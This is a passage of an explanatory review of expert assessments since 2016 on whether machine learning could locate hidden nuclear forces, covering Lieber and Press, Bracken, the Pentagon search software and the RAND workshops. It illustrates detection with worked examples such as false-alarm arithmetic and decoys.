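# Expert assessments since 2016 of how AI affects the stability of nuclear deterrence

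## What must survive for nuclear deterrence to hold, and where machine learning comes in

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an adversary from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat is credible only if the state making it could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. This depends less on how many warheads the state owns than on survivability, the likelihood that enough of its nuclear force would remain usable after an attack.

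A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack that aims to leave the opponent unable to retaliate effectively. One large obstacle has always been finding all of those forces. Missile submarines spend months under water, and crews hide truck-mounted missiles under netting and bridges and in tunnels. Since 2016, think tanks, research institutes, scholars and unofficial dialogues have asked whether machine learning, software that learns patterns from data, could remove that concealment.

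Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to defeat a second strike in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs a podcast. An attacker could destroy the defender's whole arsenal, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever was fired back. Destroying the arsenal depends most on sensor data.

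### How states protect their weapons

In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press name three ways to protect nuclear forces. Hardening means putting weapons in reinforced silos and bunkers. Concealment means moving and hiding them. Redundancy means keeping forces so large and varied that no single weakness exposes them all.

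A silo cannot move, so an attacker can learn its position in peacetime, and missiles have become accurate enough to threaten it. States therefore hide missiles at sea on nuclear-powered submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles (SSBNs), and on land on mobile launchers (vehicles that carry, raise and fire a missile).

The mix varies widely between countries. The table uses estimates for January 2026 from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The split between Russian silos and mobile launchers comes from *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen and colleagues, 2026).

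| State | Silos for intercontinental missiles | Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | SSBNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400 | 0 | 14 |
| Russia | 126 | 198 | 13 |
| China | 343 | 132 | 6 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 4 |

China's silo figure includes 320 silos for one new missile, to which Kristensen and Korda assign only 150 warheads. China also has 300 launchers for a shorter-range missile, about a third of which have a nuclear role. The United States, Russia, China and France have nuclear-armed aircraft as well.

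Among the states with smaller arsenals, India has 88 land-based launchers and has launched four SSBNs, of which perhaps three could operate. Pakistan and North Korea depend mainly on land-based missiles, and neither has an operational missile at sea. Israel is thought to have land-based missiles, aircraft and perhaps some submarine-launched cruise missiles.

Britain relies entirely on submarines, so a breakthrough in finding them would threaten its whole deterrent. A breakthrough in finding trucks would matter more for Russia, where they carry about three-fifths of the land-based intercontinental launchers. In the SIPRI paper *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) expect large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term, and worry more about states such as India, Pakistan and North Korea.

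### Three kinds of stability

The assessments mostly concern strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first, escalate in a crisis or engage in an arms race. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a study for the American research organisation RAND Corporation, divides it into three parts.

First-strike stability exists when no state can launch a surprise attack without seriously fearing devastating retaliation. Britain, for example, always keeps one of its four nuclear-armed submarines at sea with about 40 warheads, which would survive a surprise attack that destroyed the other three boats.

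Crisis stability depends on how much pressure leaders face to use nuclear weapons during a confrontation, such as those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s. Missiles with several independently aimed warheads weaken this stability. Kristensen and Korda point out that one such missile could destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos, so leaders who feared an attack might fire their own missiles early to avoid losing them.

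Arms-race stability lasts as long as neither side sees a reason to build up its arsenal. China's current nuclear expansion shows a lack of this stability. Chernavskikh and Palayer think one cause is probably Beijing's concern that advanced American conventional weapons could threaten its deterrent.

SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) uses only two categories of stability, and defines crisis stability broadly as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first. The longer list is useful because it shows that different kinds of stability can conflict. A force that retaliates automatically and on a huge scale protects well against a surprise attack, but Geist and Lohn call the same arrangement a recipe for disaster in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces to send signals.

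### From sensor to strike

An attacker who wants to destroy a hidden weapon has to collect sensor data, process it, recognise the target, keep track of it, and strike before it moves. If any of these steps fails, the weapon survives. Militaries refer to collecting and interpreting the data as intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR).

Finding an enemy's nuclear forces starts with collecting intelligence, which has improved for forces on land. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press write that the United States has since gained better radar satellites, drones, autonomous ground sensors and wider interception of signals. Synthetic aperture radar, which makes detailed images from a moving platform, works at night and through cloud.

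Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater is almost opaque to radar, so navies mostly listen for low-frequency sound against a great deal of background noise. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who gave the 80,000 Hours interview with Lalwani, mentions two possible supplements: magnetic detectors that sense a steel hull, and satellite radar to look for the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface.

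Machine learning cannot make sound carry further or bring a satellite overhead more often, but autonomy can help with collection because uncrewed vehicles can take sensors to more places and keep them there. Winter-Levy notes, however, that most uncrewed underwater vehicles have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over limited distances, so covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous fleet.

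Learning software has an obvious use in processing, which involves cleaning raw data, aligning measurements taken at different times and angles, and discarding what is plainly irrelevant. Processing also includes sensor fusion, which combines data from different sensors into one estimate of an object's location. A sound too faint to mean anything alone may merit attention if a magnetic detector registers something in the same place.

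Automatic target recognition software picks out and classifies objects such as missile launchers in sensor data. In the late 1980s an American research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to use rule-based AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for nuclear attacks on Soviet mobile launchers, but AI of that period struggled with such tasks. In 2018 Geist and Lohn still described the necessary recognition and sensor integration as forbiddingly difficult, but thought steady progress with existing techniques might be enough to make them practical.

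A launcher soon moves after it is recognised, so the attacker has to keep track of it. That takes repeated observation and software that can judge whether two images show the same truck. Machine learning could help link sightings and predict routes from past movements. American planners in the Cold War already used intelligence about how the Soviet Union moved its missiles. If the launcher enters a long tunnel or there is a gap in satellite coverage, the attacker can lose track of it and have to start the search again.

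The last step depends mostly on speed and distance. Suppose a launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour and a missile needs ten minutes to arrive. The launcher could by then be anywhere within 5 kilometres of where it was, an area of almost 80 square kilometres, though roads would narrow this somewhat. With a flight time of two minutes, the area shrinks to about 3 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the flight time, which is why Geist and Lohn conclude that a credible threat to mobile launchers needs forces based very close to them. Better recognition could guide a weapon in its final seconds, but it would not shorten the flight.

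Machine learning can therefore help most in the middle of the chain, with processing, recognition and tracking. The attacker has to complete the whole chain for nearly every weapon at about the same time. An American SSBN on patrol can carry 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each, so a single missed submarine could retaliate with 80 to 100 warheads.

### Why an accurate recogniser can still be mostly wrong

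Recognition has a difficulty of its own, which comes from the rarity of the targets. The numbers that follow are invented.

In a region with a million vehicles, 100 of them missile launchers, a recognition system that catches 99% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other vehicles would find 99 launchers and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Firing one nuclear warhead at every alarm would take about 1,100 warheads, and the United States has about 1,770 deployed for all purposes.

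Better intelligence is one remedy. If the attacker knows that the launchers are somewhere among 10,000 vehicles, the same recogniser makes only about 10 mistakes, and 91% of its alarms are right.

Another remedy is to add a second sensor. Suppose it intercepts radio signals, detects 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. On its own, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, too many to be useful. But if the attacker counts only the vehicles that both this sensor and the first recogniser flag, and the two make their mistakes independently, the first recogniser's 1,000 false alarms fall to about 10.

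| Invented case | Launchers found, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recogniser, a million vehicles | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Same recogniser, 10,000 vehicles | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| Two sensors must agree, a million vehicles | 89 | 10 | 90% |
| Two sensors must agree, 400 decoys added | 89 | 366 | 20% |

Requiring both signals to agree makes the attacker miss 11 launchers instead of one. If these were Russia's Yars launchers, whose missiles carry about three warheads each, about 33 warheads would survive. Software that weighs both signals together, without requiring them to agree, would miss fewer launchers. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the two sensors err independently. A military fuel tanker might look like a launcher and use the same radios, in which case both sensors would make the same mistake.

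Decoys exploit this. In the last row the defender adds 400 dummies that set off both sensors as often as a real launcher does, and the share of correct alarms drops from 90% to 20%. Dummies that fooled only the first recogniser would add four false alarms. Sensor fusion therefore forces the defender to build better decoys, which look, sound and transmit like real launchers, but it does not defeat decoys outright. Decoys also work at sea, where a navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. A defender can also tamper with the recogniser's inputs in subtler ways.

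### What kinds of evidence there are

Real detection rates against Russian launchers or American submarines are among governments' most closely guarded secrets, so public assessments use different ways to work around the missing data.

Several of these assessments rest on expert workshops. RAND held three in 2017, and SIPRI brought specialists together in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York. Workshops can identify dangers that no single discipline would have noticed and show where informed people disagree, but they cannot establish that a sensor works, and their results depend on who attends. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the AI engineers at their sessions were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues, so the view that AI will change little may have been underrepresented.

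Modelling requires an author to put numbers on the argument. Lieber and Press, for instance, used geographical analysis and a set of unclassified models to estimate how well counterforce attacks might work. A model shows what follows from its assumptions and which of them matter most. In the invented example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise the share of correct alarms from 9% to about 50%. Readers of such a study should first look for the number that, like this false-alarm rate, most affects the result, and ask where it came from.

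Physics-based analysis starts with what sensors can detect, such as how far away a quiet submarine can be heard over ocean noise. It gives the strongest reason to think that better software alone will not be enough. It is less useful for assessing sensors that nobody has thought of yet, and it cannot predict what a frightened government would do.

Reports of dialogues between nuclear rivals are a better source on what each side fears. In a track-two dialogue, experts from rival countries talk without speaking officially for their governments; a track 1.5 dialogue also includes officials in a private capacity. The reports are poor evidence about sensors, and participants may have reasons to exaggerate or hold back. But Geist and Lohn argue that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do. A state that wrongly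 thinks its launchers have been found may still disperse them, build more, or raise their alert level.

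## The first studies, 2016 and 2017: from accurate missiles to finding hidden ones

For most of the nuclear age, scholars assumed that an attacker could not target missile submarines or truck-mounted missiles because it could not find them. American intelligence agencies spent heavily on trying to find them. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), by the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, reconstructs that effort from declassified histories, memoirs and press reports, and concludes that it was much more successful than most scholars believed. Two studies, by Paul Bracken in 2016 and by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in 2017, then moved the debate about disarming strikes from the accuracy of missiles to the search for hidden ones.

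### What the United States could track in the Cold War

The clearest successes were at sea. Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so the submarines had to sail into the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy had laid underwater microphones that used the deep sound channel, a layer of the ocean where sound stays clear over hundreds of miles. Computers ashore picked the submarines out of the background noise and gave a rough position. A quiet American attack submarine then found the Soviet boat and followed it, sometimes for most of its patrol. In 1970, American submarines collided at least three times with boats they were trailing.

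The Soviet Union responded with longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay in defended waters close to home, where the sea was too shallow for the deep sound channel. The US Navy developed new sensors to follow them there. The admiral who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s later recalled knowing exactly where the Soviet submarines were, in port or at sea. But his recollection doesn't establish how often the Navy detected them, and many of the relevant records are still secret.

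Missiles carried on trucks were a newer problem. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile, in 1985, and the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to target such weapons the same year. According to an official history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the requirement was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the force. Meeting that minimum would still have left a quarter to half of the missiles able to retaliate.

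Mobile launchers of this kind usually travel with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a security vehicle and a support truck with a field kitchen. The crews talk to each other and to headquarters, which gave American eavesdroppers plenty to intercept. Satellites could locate the source of a transmission only to within several kilometres, but decoded messages could give a far more precise location. If analysts had learned from earlier deployments which launch site a code name referred to, they could locate the missile from one routine position report. Long and Green stress that this kind of knowledge takes a long time to build up.

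It is unclear how often the hunt for mobile missiles succeeded. Censors blacked out both pages about it in the NSA history. Long and Green rely on hints, such as a Russian officer's remark, citing Western press reports, that intercepted signals had revealed the positions of Soviet rail-mobile missiles. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any particular time.

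Long and Green think the usual counter-example, the 1991 hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, is weak evidence about nuclear forces. The United States flew about 1,500 sorties in that hunt without a confirmed kill. But the American-led coalition had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, used conventional weapons that needed exact positions, and took few risks because the missiles were a modest threat. A Scud also weighed less than half as much as an SS-25, which made it easier to move and hide.

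Iraqi crews also received their orders by landline and courier, so there was little to intercept. A nuclear force could do the same, but its launchers would have to keep returning to telephone lines or meeting points. Orders to retaliate would also travel slowly, or not at all if the first strike destroyed the lines or killed the leadership. A government could avoid the delay by authorising crews in advance to fire on their own, but even governments under serious threat have been reluctant to do that.

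### Bracken on radio traffic and cheap sensors

Bracken, a Yale professor of management and political science, also started from the radio traffic around a mobile missile, but expected cheap commercial technology to exploit it. In *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, he compares the messages that silo and mobile missiles need. The crew of a missile in a silo only has to receive the order to fire. Commanders of a mobile missile also have to tell its crew where, when and how to move. Someone has to get spare parts, supplies and technicians to the new site. Each move also changes the missile's position relative to its target, so the crew needs new aiming data.

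Safety precautions add to the radio traffic. Most countries keep the warhead crew separate from the launch crew to prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch, and the convoy needs guards with their own vehicles. The crews and guards have to coordinate by radio, because laying cables in advance would reveal the sites.

Most of the tools Bracken has in mind come from police work and business. Police cars carry cameras that read thousands of number plates in a few minutes and check them against a list. Police also use devices that imitate a mobile-phone mast to get phones' locations. A military could use the same devices, along with drones and hacked security cameras, to follow the technicians and guards who travel with a missile.

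One such sighting is of little use by itself, so Bracken calls data analytics, meaning software that combines scattered sightings and directs the search, the linchpin. He compares it to the methods of companies such as Uber, which sends cars to parts of a city before demand rises there, and insurers, which score drivers by how likely they are to crash and how much the crash would cost. A military could score each missile similarly, by the chance that it is in a given place, the payload it carries and how soon it could move.

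In a hypothetical search directed by such software, one valley has a 20% chance of hiding a missile with one warhead, and another has a 10% chance of hiding a missile with four. The expected number of warheads is 0.2 in the first valley and 0.4 in the second, so the software sends a drone to the second valley first. If the drone finds nothing, and had an 80% chance of spotting a missile if one was there, the chance that the valley hides a missile drops from 10% to about 2%. The expected number of warheads there falls to about 0.09, so the software sends the drone to the first valley. No human staff could keep such a calculation up to date for thousands of places with new reports constantly arriving.

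Bracken thinks that without such software the hunt would resemble the Cold War search for submarines, with some lucky finds but too few to limit retaliation to an acceptable level. If Long and Green are right, he understates what the US Navy achieved.

A more serious weakness of the business analogy is that missile crews do not want to be found. Uber drivers run the app because they want customers to find them, and the insurer's customers agree to carry a tracker, but missile commanders can ban phones, swap number plates and disconnect security cameras from the network. Hunters would then have only the traffic a missile unit cannot avoid, and the 2016 essay does not estimate how much that is.

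Bracken argues more broadly that the nuclear balance has to take account of improvements in search as well as in accuracy. If a state has 50 mobile launchers and its rival learns to find and destroy 40 of them, the state can count on only 10 for retaliation, even though neither side has built a new missile. Arms control would struggle to prevent this because modern businesses depend on cameras, computer vision and data analytics. Highly enriched uranium and nuclear missiles were easier to control in the Cold War because they had no commercial market.

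Bracken (2020) developed the argument in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a much longer report for the same institute. Its central idea is "high touch" reconnaissance, which he defines as "frequent, stealthy, tailored contact between reconnaissance systems and a target." Cold War reconnaissance was "low touch" because satellites passed over at intervals, spy flights were cumbersome and agents seldom reported. In high-touch reconnaissance, a drone may film a convoy in the morning, a hacked camera may catch it at a junction at noon, and an informer may report its arrival that night. Bracken does not expect the breakthrough to come from any one sensor, such as a satellite that sees everything.

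AI is more prominent in this report than in the 2016 essay, which was mostly about "cyber technology" and data analytics. Bracken now thinks AI will be necessary to aim these sensors, find targets in the data they collect and send those targets to weapons. He reports great concern among American and British nuclear planners about tracking and cyberattacks, but adds that programmes for hunting mobile missiles are highly secret in every country.

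Bracken worries most about what this would do in a crisis. A government may send its missiles out of their garrisons to protect them, or to show that it is willing to risk war. He writes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States did not know where many Soviet missiles were. In a future crisis, a major power might be able to locate dispersed missiles precisely and attack them with conventional weapons, and the other government might know that. Dispersing missiles to show resolve and deter an attack could then provoke one.

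### The Pentagon's search software

The US government was already trying out part of this when Bracken's essay appeared. Defense One reported in *The Increasingly Automated Hunt for Mobile Missile Launchers* (2016) that American intelligence agencies were spending $10 million to train computers to spot launcher-shaped objects in satellite, aircraft and drone images. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, gave the example of a machine looking for a transporter 15 metres long and 4.7 metres wide. The software also learned from analysts' corrections, much as photo apps learned to recognise faces from the names users attached to them.

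This project was small by military standards and was meant to warn analysts. North Korea had fired two missiles from a mobile launcher that March, and the Pentagon had little notice. Officials hoped eventually to monitor thousands of sites around the world and flag any that began to look threatening. An object with the dimensions Work gave would be easy to tell apart from ordinary lorries, which are only about half as wide. Searching for that shape would not help find launchers disguised as ordinary lorries or shipping containers, which Defense One described as especially hard to spot.

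The Pentagon soon became interested in attack as well as warning. Breaking Defense (2019) reported in February that the Pentagon was asking companies for ways to find and strike mobile launchers, with flight demonstrations by 2021.

### Lieber and Press on why accuracy was no longer the limit

Lieber and Press (2017), in the journal article *The New Era of Counterforce*, quantify both missile accuracy and the search for hidden missiles. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo. By 2017 the chance was about 90% according to their Belfer Center brief, or 80% according to the article, which assumes for this calculation that a fifth of missiles malfunction. Better guidance accounts for most of the change. It also reduced the risk that a warhead would miss and throw up a cloud of debris that could wreck the next one. Because of that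 risk, planners had gained little from aiming more than two warheads at each silo.

Accuracy alone could not disarm an opponent that had mobile missiles, but it made finding them more valuable. In Lieber and Press's model, a 1985 attack with two warheads per silo leaves 42 of 200 silos intact. If the country also had 100 launchers on the road, an attacker who found and destroyed them all would still face retaliation from 42 missiles. With modern missiles, and reserves to replace any that malfunction, the model leaves no silos intact, so the only surviving missiles would be on launchers the attacker failed to destroy.

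This is only a model's output, as Lieber and Press say, and it doesn't account for the defender detecting the attack and firing its missiles before the warheads land. But it explains why they regard getting intelligence on targets, especially mobile ones, as the biggest remaining obstacle to a disarming strike.

They see five trends that are reducing this obstacle. The first is a greater variety of platforms, from drones to sensors tethered to the seabed, along with spying through computer networks. Sensors also collect more kinds of signal, including vapours leaking from a distant facility.

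The third trend, persistence, matters most for mobile missiles. Early spy planes and satellites took snapshots, which were enough to count weapons but not to follow them. A drone can now circle near a border, and a hidden ground sensor can watch a road junction for months or years.

The last two are finer resolution and faster transmission. The first American spy satellites could make out objects about 25 feet across. By 2017 commercial satellites could make out objects one foot across, and American spy satellites reportedly could make out objects less than four inches across. The first satellites used film and ejected each finished roll in a canister, which an aircraft caught in mid-air, so the earliest pictures of a mission could take weeks to reach an analyst. Modern satellites and drones send their images almost at once.

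### A model of North Korea's roads

Lieber and Press modelled an American-led hunt for North Korea's mobile missiles to see what such sensors might achieve together. They assumed that the launchers stay in hardened shelters in peacetime and that some disperse in a war. They used a digital map of the country's roads to calculate which stretches a satellite or drone could see past the mountains, and how often satellites would come within view.

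| Sensors | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites | Each scans a strip 150 km wide; the United States and its allies share data from 20 satellites | About 90% of roads visible on a usable pass; as little as 24 minutes between passes |
| Four drones outside North Korea | They circle 80 km from its territory with radar that reaches 240 km | 54% of roads under continuous watch |
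| Four stealth drones inside North Korea | Each has 5 minutes to fly towards a suspect vehicle, with sensors that reach 50 km | 84% of roads within reach |
| Both sets of drones | As above | 97% of roads |

Lieber and Press took the 150-kilometre strip from research that had used a civilian Canadian satellite to track moving ships. One of the researchers told them the method should also work for trucks. If the strip is centred on a missile garrison, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour would need about two hours to drive out of it.

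The gap between satellite passes depends heavily on allied satellites. Each satellite makes roughly 2.5 usable passes a day, so 20 satellites would make about 50, or one every 29 minutes on average, close to Lieber and Press's figure of 24 minutes. The six American satellites alone would pass about every 96 minutes, long enough for a launcher to drive 64 kilometres, compared with 16 kilometres in 24 minutes. The other 14 belong to Germany, Italy, Japan and Israel, and Lieber and Press say they do not know whether arrangements exist to share such images quickly.

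Keeping four drones on station takes at least 12 aircraft, not counting any lost to air defences. The stealth drones would fly low to stay out of sight, and would go to identify a vehicle once a satellite, a ground sensor or another drone had detected it. They would not search the whole country themselves.

The 97% figure is the share of the road network on which a drone could get a clear view, if the drones survive and the launcher is on a road. It is not the chance of finding a launcher, because a launcher parked in a tunnel is out of view and a moving one may look like any other heavy vehicle. Satellite radar can show only that a moving object is about the size of a truck.

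Lieber and Press think that this might sometimes be enough. If North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, the United States might attack any large vehicle near a missile garrison, especially if it could do so with conventional weapons. But the article doesn't give the number of ordinary trucks on North Korean roads or a false-alarm rate, and both are needed to estimate how many of the alarms would be right.

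The result also applies only to North Korea. Lieber and Press say only in a footnote that the figures do not carry over directly to Russia or China, which have larger territories, bigger arsenals and more modern defences. China covers about 80 times the area of North Korea, and Russia about 140 times. The Czech scholar Jan Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, a review for the scholarly network H-Diplo, thought readers could easily overestimate how exposed mobile launchers are. Later studies modelled launcher tracking in larger countries.

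### Why data processing became the bottleneck

Coverage on this scale produces more data than people can look at. Lieber and Press estimate that a radar satellite can image up to twelve squares, each 150 kilometres on a side, in one pass over North Korea, for a total of 270,000 square kilometres. Fifty passes a day could produce up to 13.5 million square kilometres of imagery, enough to cover the country more than 100 times. In its report on Lieber and Press's work, Inside Science, the news service of the American Institute of Physics, listed the volume of satellite data among the challenges.

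The analysis also has to be quick, because a launcher can drive 40 kilometres in an hour. In the early Cold War, much of the delay came from getting the film home. Faster transmission removed most of that, but someone still had to examine the pictures. A senior defence official told Defense One in 2016 that this largely manual process had to be automated.

Better data processing had already improved the sensors. Synthetic aperture radar on satellites once could not image moving vehicles, so it was of limited use for hunting trucks. Engineers then developed new ways to process the radar data that revealed a vehicle's position, speed and direction.

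Lieber and Press were writing about computing in general. Their 2017 article mentions AI only in passing, in a list of products of the computer revolution, and none of their five trends is about analysing data. Press (2023) updated the trends in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*. He dropped faster transmission and, "perhaps most importantly", added leaps in computer processing power. He wrote that AI was helping to sort raw intelligence and pick out hidden and moving targets from the background.

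The former American arms control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller also warned, in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), that widespread sensors and big data analysis were together making retaliatory forces detectable. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024), Fetter and Sankaran re-examined whether new technologies could keep mobile forces under constant watch.

Press did not support his new emphasis with a public test against real launchers or submarines. He writes that nobody outside a few offices in the Pentagon can measure the balance between hiders and hunters precisely, and that even Russia and China are probably unsure how well their forces would survive. He bases his case on two trends, that processors are getting faster and that the software is training on more recordings of submarines and missile launchers.

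Sceptics object that a defender can fool such software. Press replies that early systems were easy to fool, but that machine learning is good at finding subtle patterns in noise. This is only a partial answer, since the defender decides what its launchers and decoys look like and can change them after the adversary has trained its software. Press also points out that even sceptics expect nuclear commanders to become less confident that their weapons would survive.

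### Submarines and the missing data

Lieber and Press had much less evidence about forces at sea. They used the Cold War record to show that missile submarines had been vulnerable before. The Soviet Union did not know the extent of the problem until the late 1960s, when it learned that the United States was tracking its submarines. It then took more than a decade to develop good countermeasures. Lieber and Press describe concealment as a "fail deadly" strategy because a force can go from safe to exposed almost overnight once an opponent learns how to find the weapons, and its owner may not notice.

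At the time, they could only list technologies that might help find submarines, such as low-frequency active sonar, laser detection, underwater drones and software to sift large amounts of sensor data. They acknowledged that a well-run modern submarine in a large ocean was still very hard to find.

Ludvik pointed out that the analysis lacked current data on submarines and the forces that hunt them, because that data was secret. Lieber and Press could therefore show how vulnerable submarines had been and might become, but not how vulnerable they were in 2017.

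Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, a published exchange with Lieber and Press, objected more fundamentally that the article gave no valid technical basis for doubting the safety of American missile submarines. They said it assumed that better listening and data processing would help find submarines again because they had done so once, and that it ignored physical limits.

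Snyder and Pelopidas wanted the analysis to begin with the greatest distance at which a listening device could detect an American missile submarine. That distance determines how closely a hunter must follow, and so how feasible it is to trail the whole fleet. Exact noise levels are secret, but Snyder and Pelopidas cite a 1980s estimate of 90 to 110 decibels for the Ohio class, which the United States still operates. An analyst could have used that estimate to calculate the detection distance at least roughly.

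This objection is stronger than Ludvik's because it gives a reason to doubt that the Cold War pattern will repeat. Processing can separate a faint sound from noise only if enough of the sound reaches the microphone. Ohio-class submarines are much quieter than the loud Soviet submarines that the US Navy followed successfully. Later studies of submarine detection examine the calculation.

### Whether defenders can keep up

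Lieber and Press expected governments to respond with jammers, decoys, anti-satellite weapons and better-timed movements. Lieber told Inside Science that North Korea would have its own countermeasures to whatever the United States developed. Lieber and Press nevertheless predicted that states hunting for nuclear forces would have the advantage, partly because they are usually richer than their rivals and know more about sensors.

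They also argue that many countermeasures fix one weakness by making another worse. A launcher crew that stays off the radio is harder to locate but easier to cut off from its commanders. If launchers avoid coastal roads to escape drones offshore, they crowd into a smaller area inland. Extra guards or air defences around a hiding place may reveal that something valuable is there. The defender also has to counter every sensor at once, because jamming radar satellites would still leave North Korea exposed to optical satellites, drones and ground sensors.

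In the North Korean model, the stealth drones depend on other sensors to direct their search, so a defender that blinds those sensors also makes the drones less useful. How much protection this gives depends on how many independent ways the attacker has to detect the same launcher, which the article does not estimate.

Lieber and Press call their argument *The Erosion of Stalemate*, but their Belfer Center brief states that governments can still deploy nuclear arsenals in ways that protect them from disarming strikes. They expect the most powerful countries to do this successfully and weaker ones with small arsenals to struggle.

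In 2023 Press suggested that a safer force might combine mobile weapons with hardened ones, so that an attacker would have to solve two different problems. Hunting down mobile launchers would also take time, giving warning that a wider attack was under way. A country with advanced technology but limited money might rely on submarines with nuclear cruise missiles, aircraft with bombs stored in vaults under hardened shelters, and some mobile missiles on land. Press opposes relying on submarines alone, which is what Britain does.

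The two studies lead to different policies. Bracken wants governments to start thinking about the long-term dangers of an arms race now, as the superpowers eventually did in the 1960s. Lieber and Press doubt that restraint would achieve much, because the sensors and precise weapons that threaten nuclear forces are also the basis of modern conventional warfare, and the United States will keep improving them anyway. They are also wary of further nuclear cuts, because a treaty that removes missiles but not conventional weapons leaves an attacker with fewer targets and many of the weapons it could use to destroy them.

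Ludvik noted that small nuclear arsenals have always been vulnerable and that stronger states have considered attacking them. Yet no past crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of a first strike ended in a disarming strike. He attributed this mainly to the threat of conventional retaliation, but also to alliances, norms and geography. Better sensors and software cannot settle how far those restraints would hold if an attacker could find nearly every launcher, and Ludvik left that question to further research.

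## The RAND and Livermore expert workshops, 2017 and 2018

In spring 2017, the RAND Corporation brought AI researchers and nuclear specialists together to discuss how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. Edward Geist, a nuclear security specialist, and Andrew Lohn, an engineer, wrote up the results in 2018. Their central argument is that software for tracking mobile missile launchers could make war more likely even if it did not work, as long as an adversary believed it did. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, held its own workshop in September 2018. A year later, two of its researchers examined whether image-recognition software could find the launchers.

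### RAND's three workshops

The series opened at RAND's office in Santa Monica on 1 May 2017, with 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. The organisers reasoned that world politics is easier to predict than AI, so they began with possible futures:

- Russia gains a large lead over the United States in long-range nuclear weapons by the early 2030s, after the New START arms control treaty collapses.
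- China builds its arsenal up to parity with the United States and Russia.
- Pakistan uses short-range nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw.
- A collapsing North Korean regime attacks South Korea, Japan and China.

Participants specified the weapons and sensors each country would have, then looked for uses of AI that each government might want. They assumed that future weapons would resemble those already in development, because militaries buy equipment slowly while software changes fast. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would make a standoff more dangerous, but they also thought that every destabilising technology would have a stabilising counter.

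The San Francisco workshop on 25 May had the most AI expertise. Seven of its 19 participants described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. They split into groups to discuss whether AI could track and target an adversary's retaliatory forces. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one program learns to make fakes that a second program cannot tell from real examples. The group thought that such methods can fool nearly all learning software, and that states would use them to hide their launchers.

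Government officials joined the last workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June. The 15 participants included people from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department's arms control bureau. Eight focused on nuclear issues and five on AI, though most of those five worked on policy. When asked how they would defeat an adversary's tracking system, participants suggested attacking its sensors and communications instead of its software. They reached no consensus on the main technical dispute of the series, over the fakes discussed in San Francisco. Geist and Lohn think this may be because most participants did not know the technical details.

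### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

Geist and Lohn set aside two extreme futures. If AI progress stalled, the nuclear balance would change little, and if machines came to far surpass human intelligence, they would save or destroy humanity regardless of nuclear strategy. Their paper focuses on the cases in between, where AI improves a great deal but still makes mistakes. Opinions about those cases fell into three camps.

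"Complacents" expect AI to have little effect on the nuclear balance. They think that an attacker will have too little data, and that even in 2040 software will not reliably tell real launchers from decoys. They also doubt that a computer could judge better than people when to escalate a nuclear crisis, unless it could outperform people at almost everything. They tend to think more about technology than strategy.

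"Alarmists" expect AI to expose forces that are now safe, or to upset the balance in some other way. Some would never give an algorithm any part in nuclear decisions. A few participants were uneasy because they had seen earlier attempts to write such algorithms produce poor results. Alarmists also argue that a tracking system can do harm merely by seeming effective, because a state that fears losing its second-strike capability may build more weapons or strike first.

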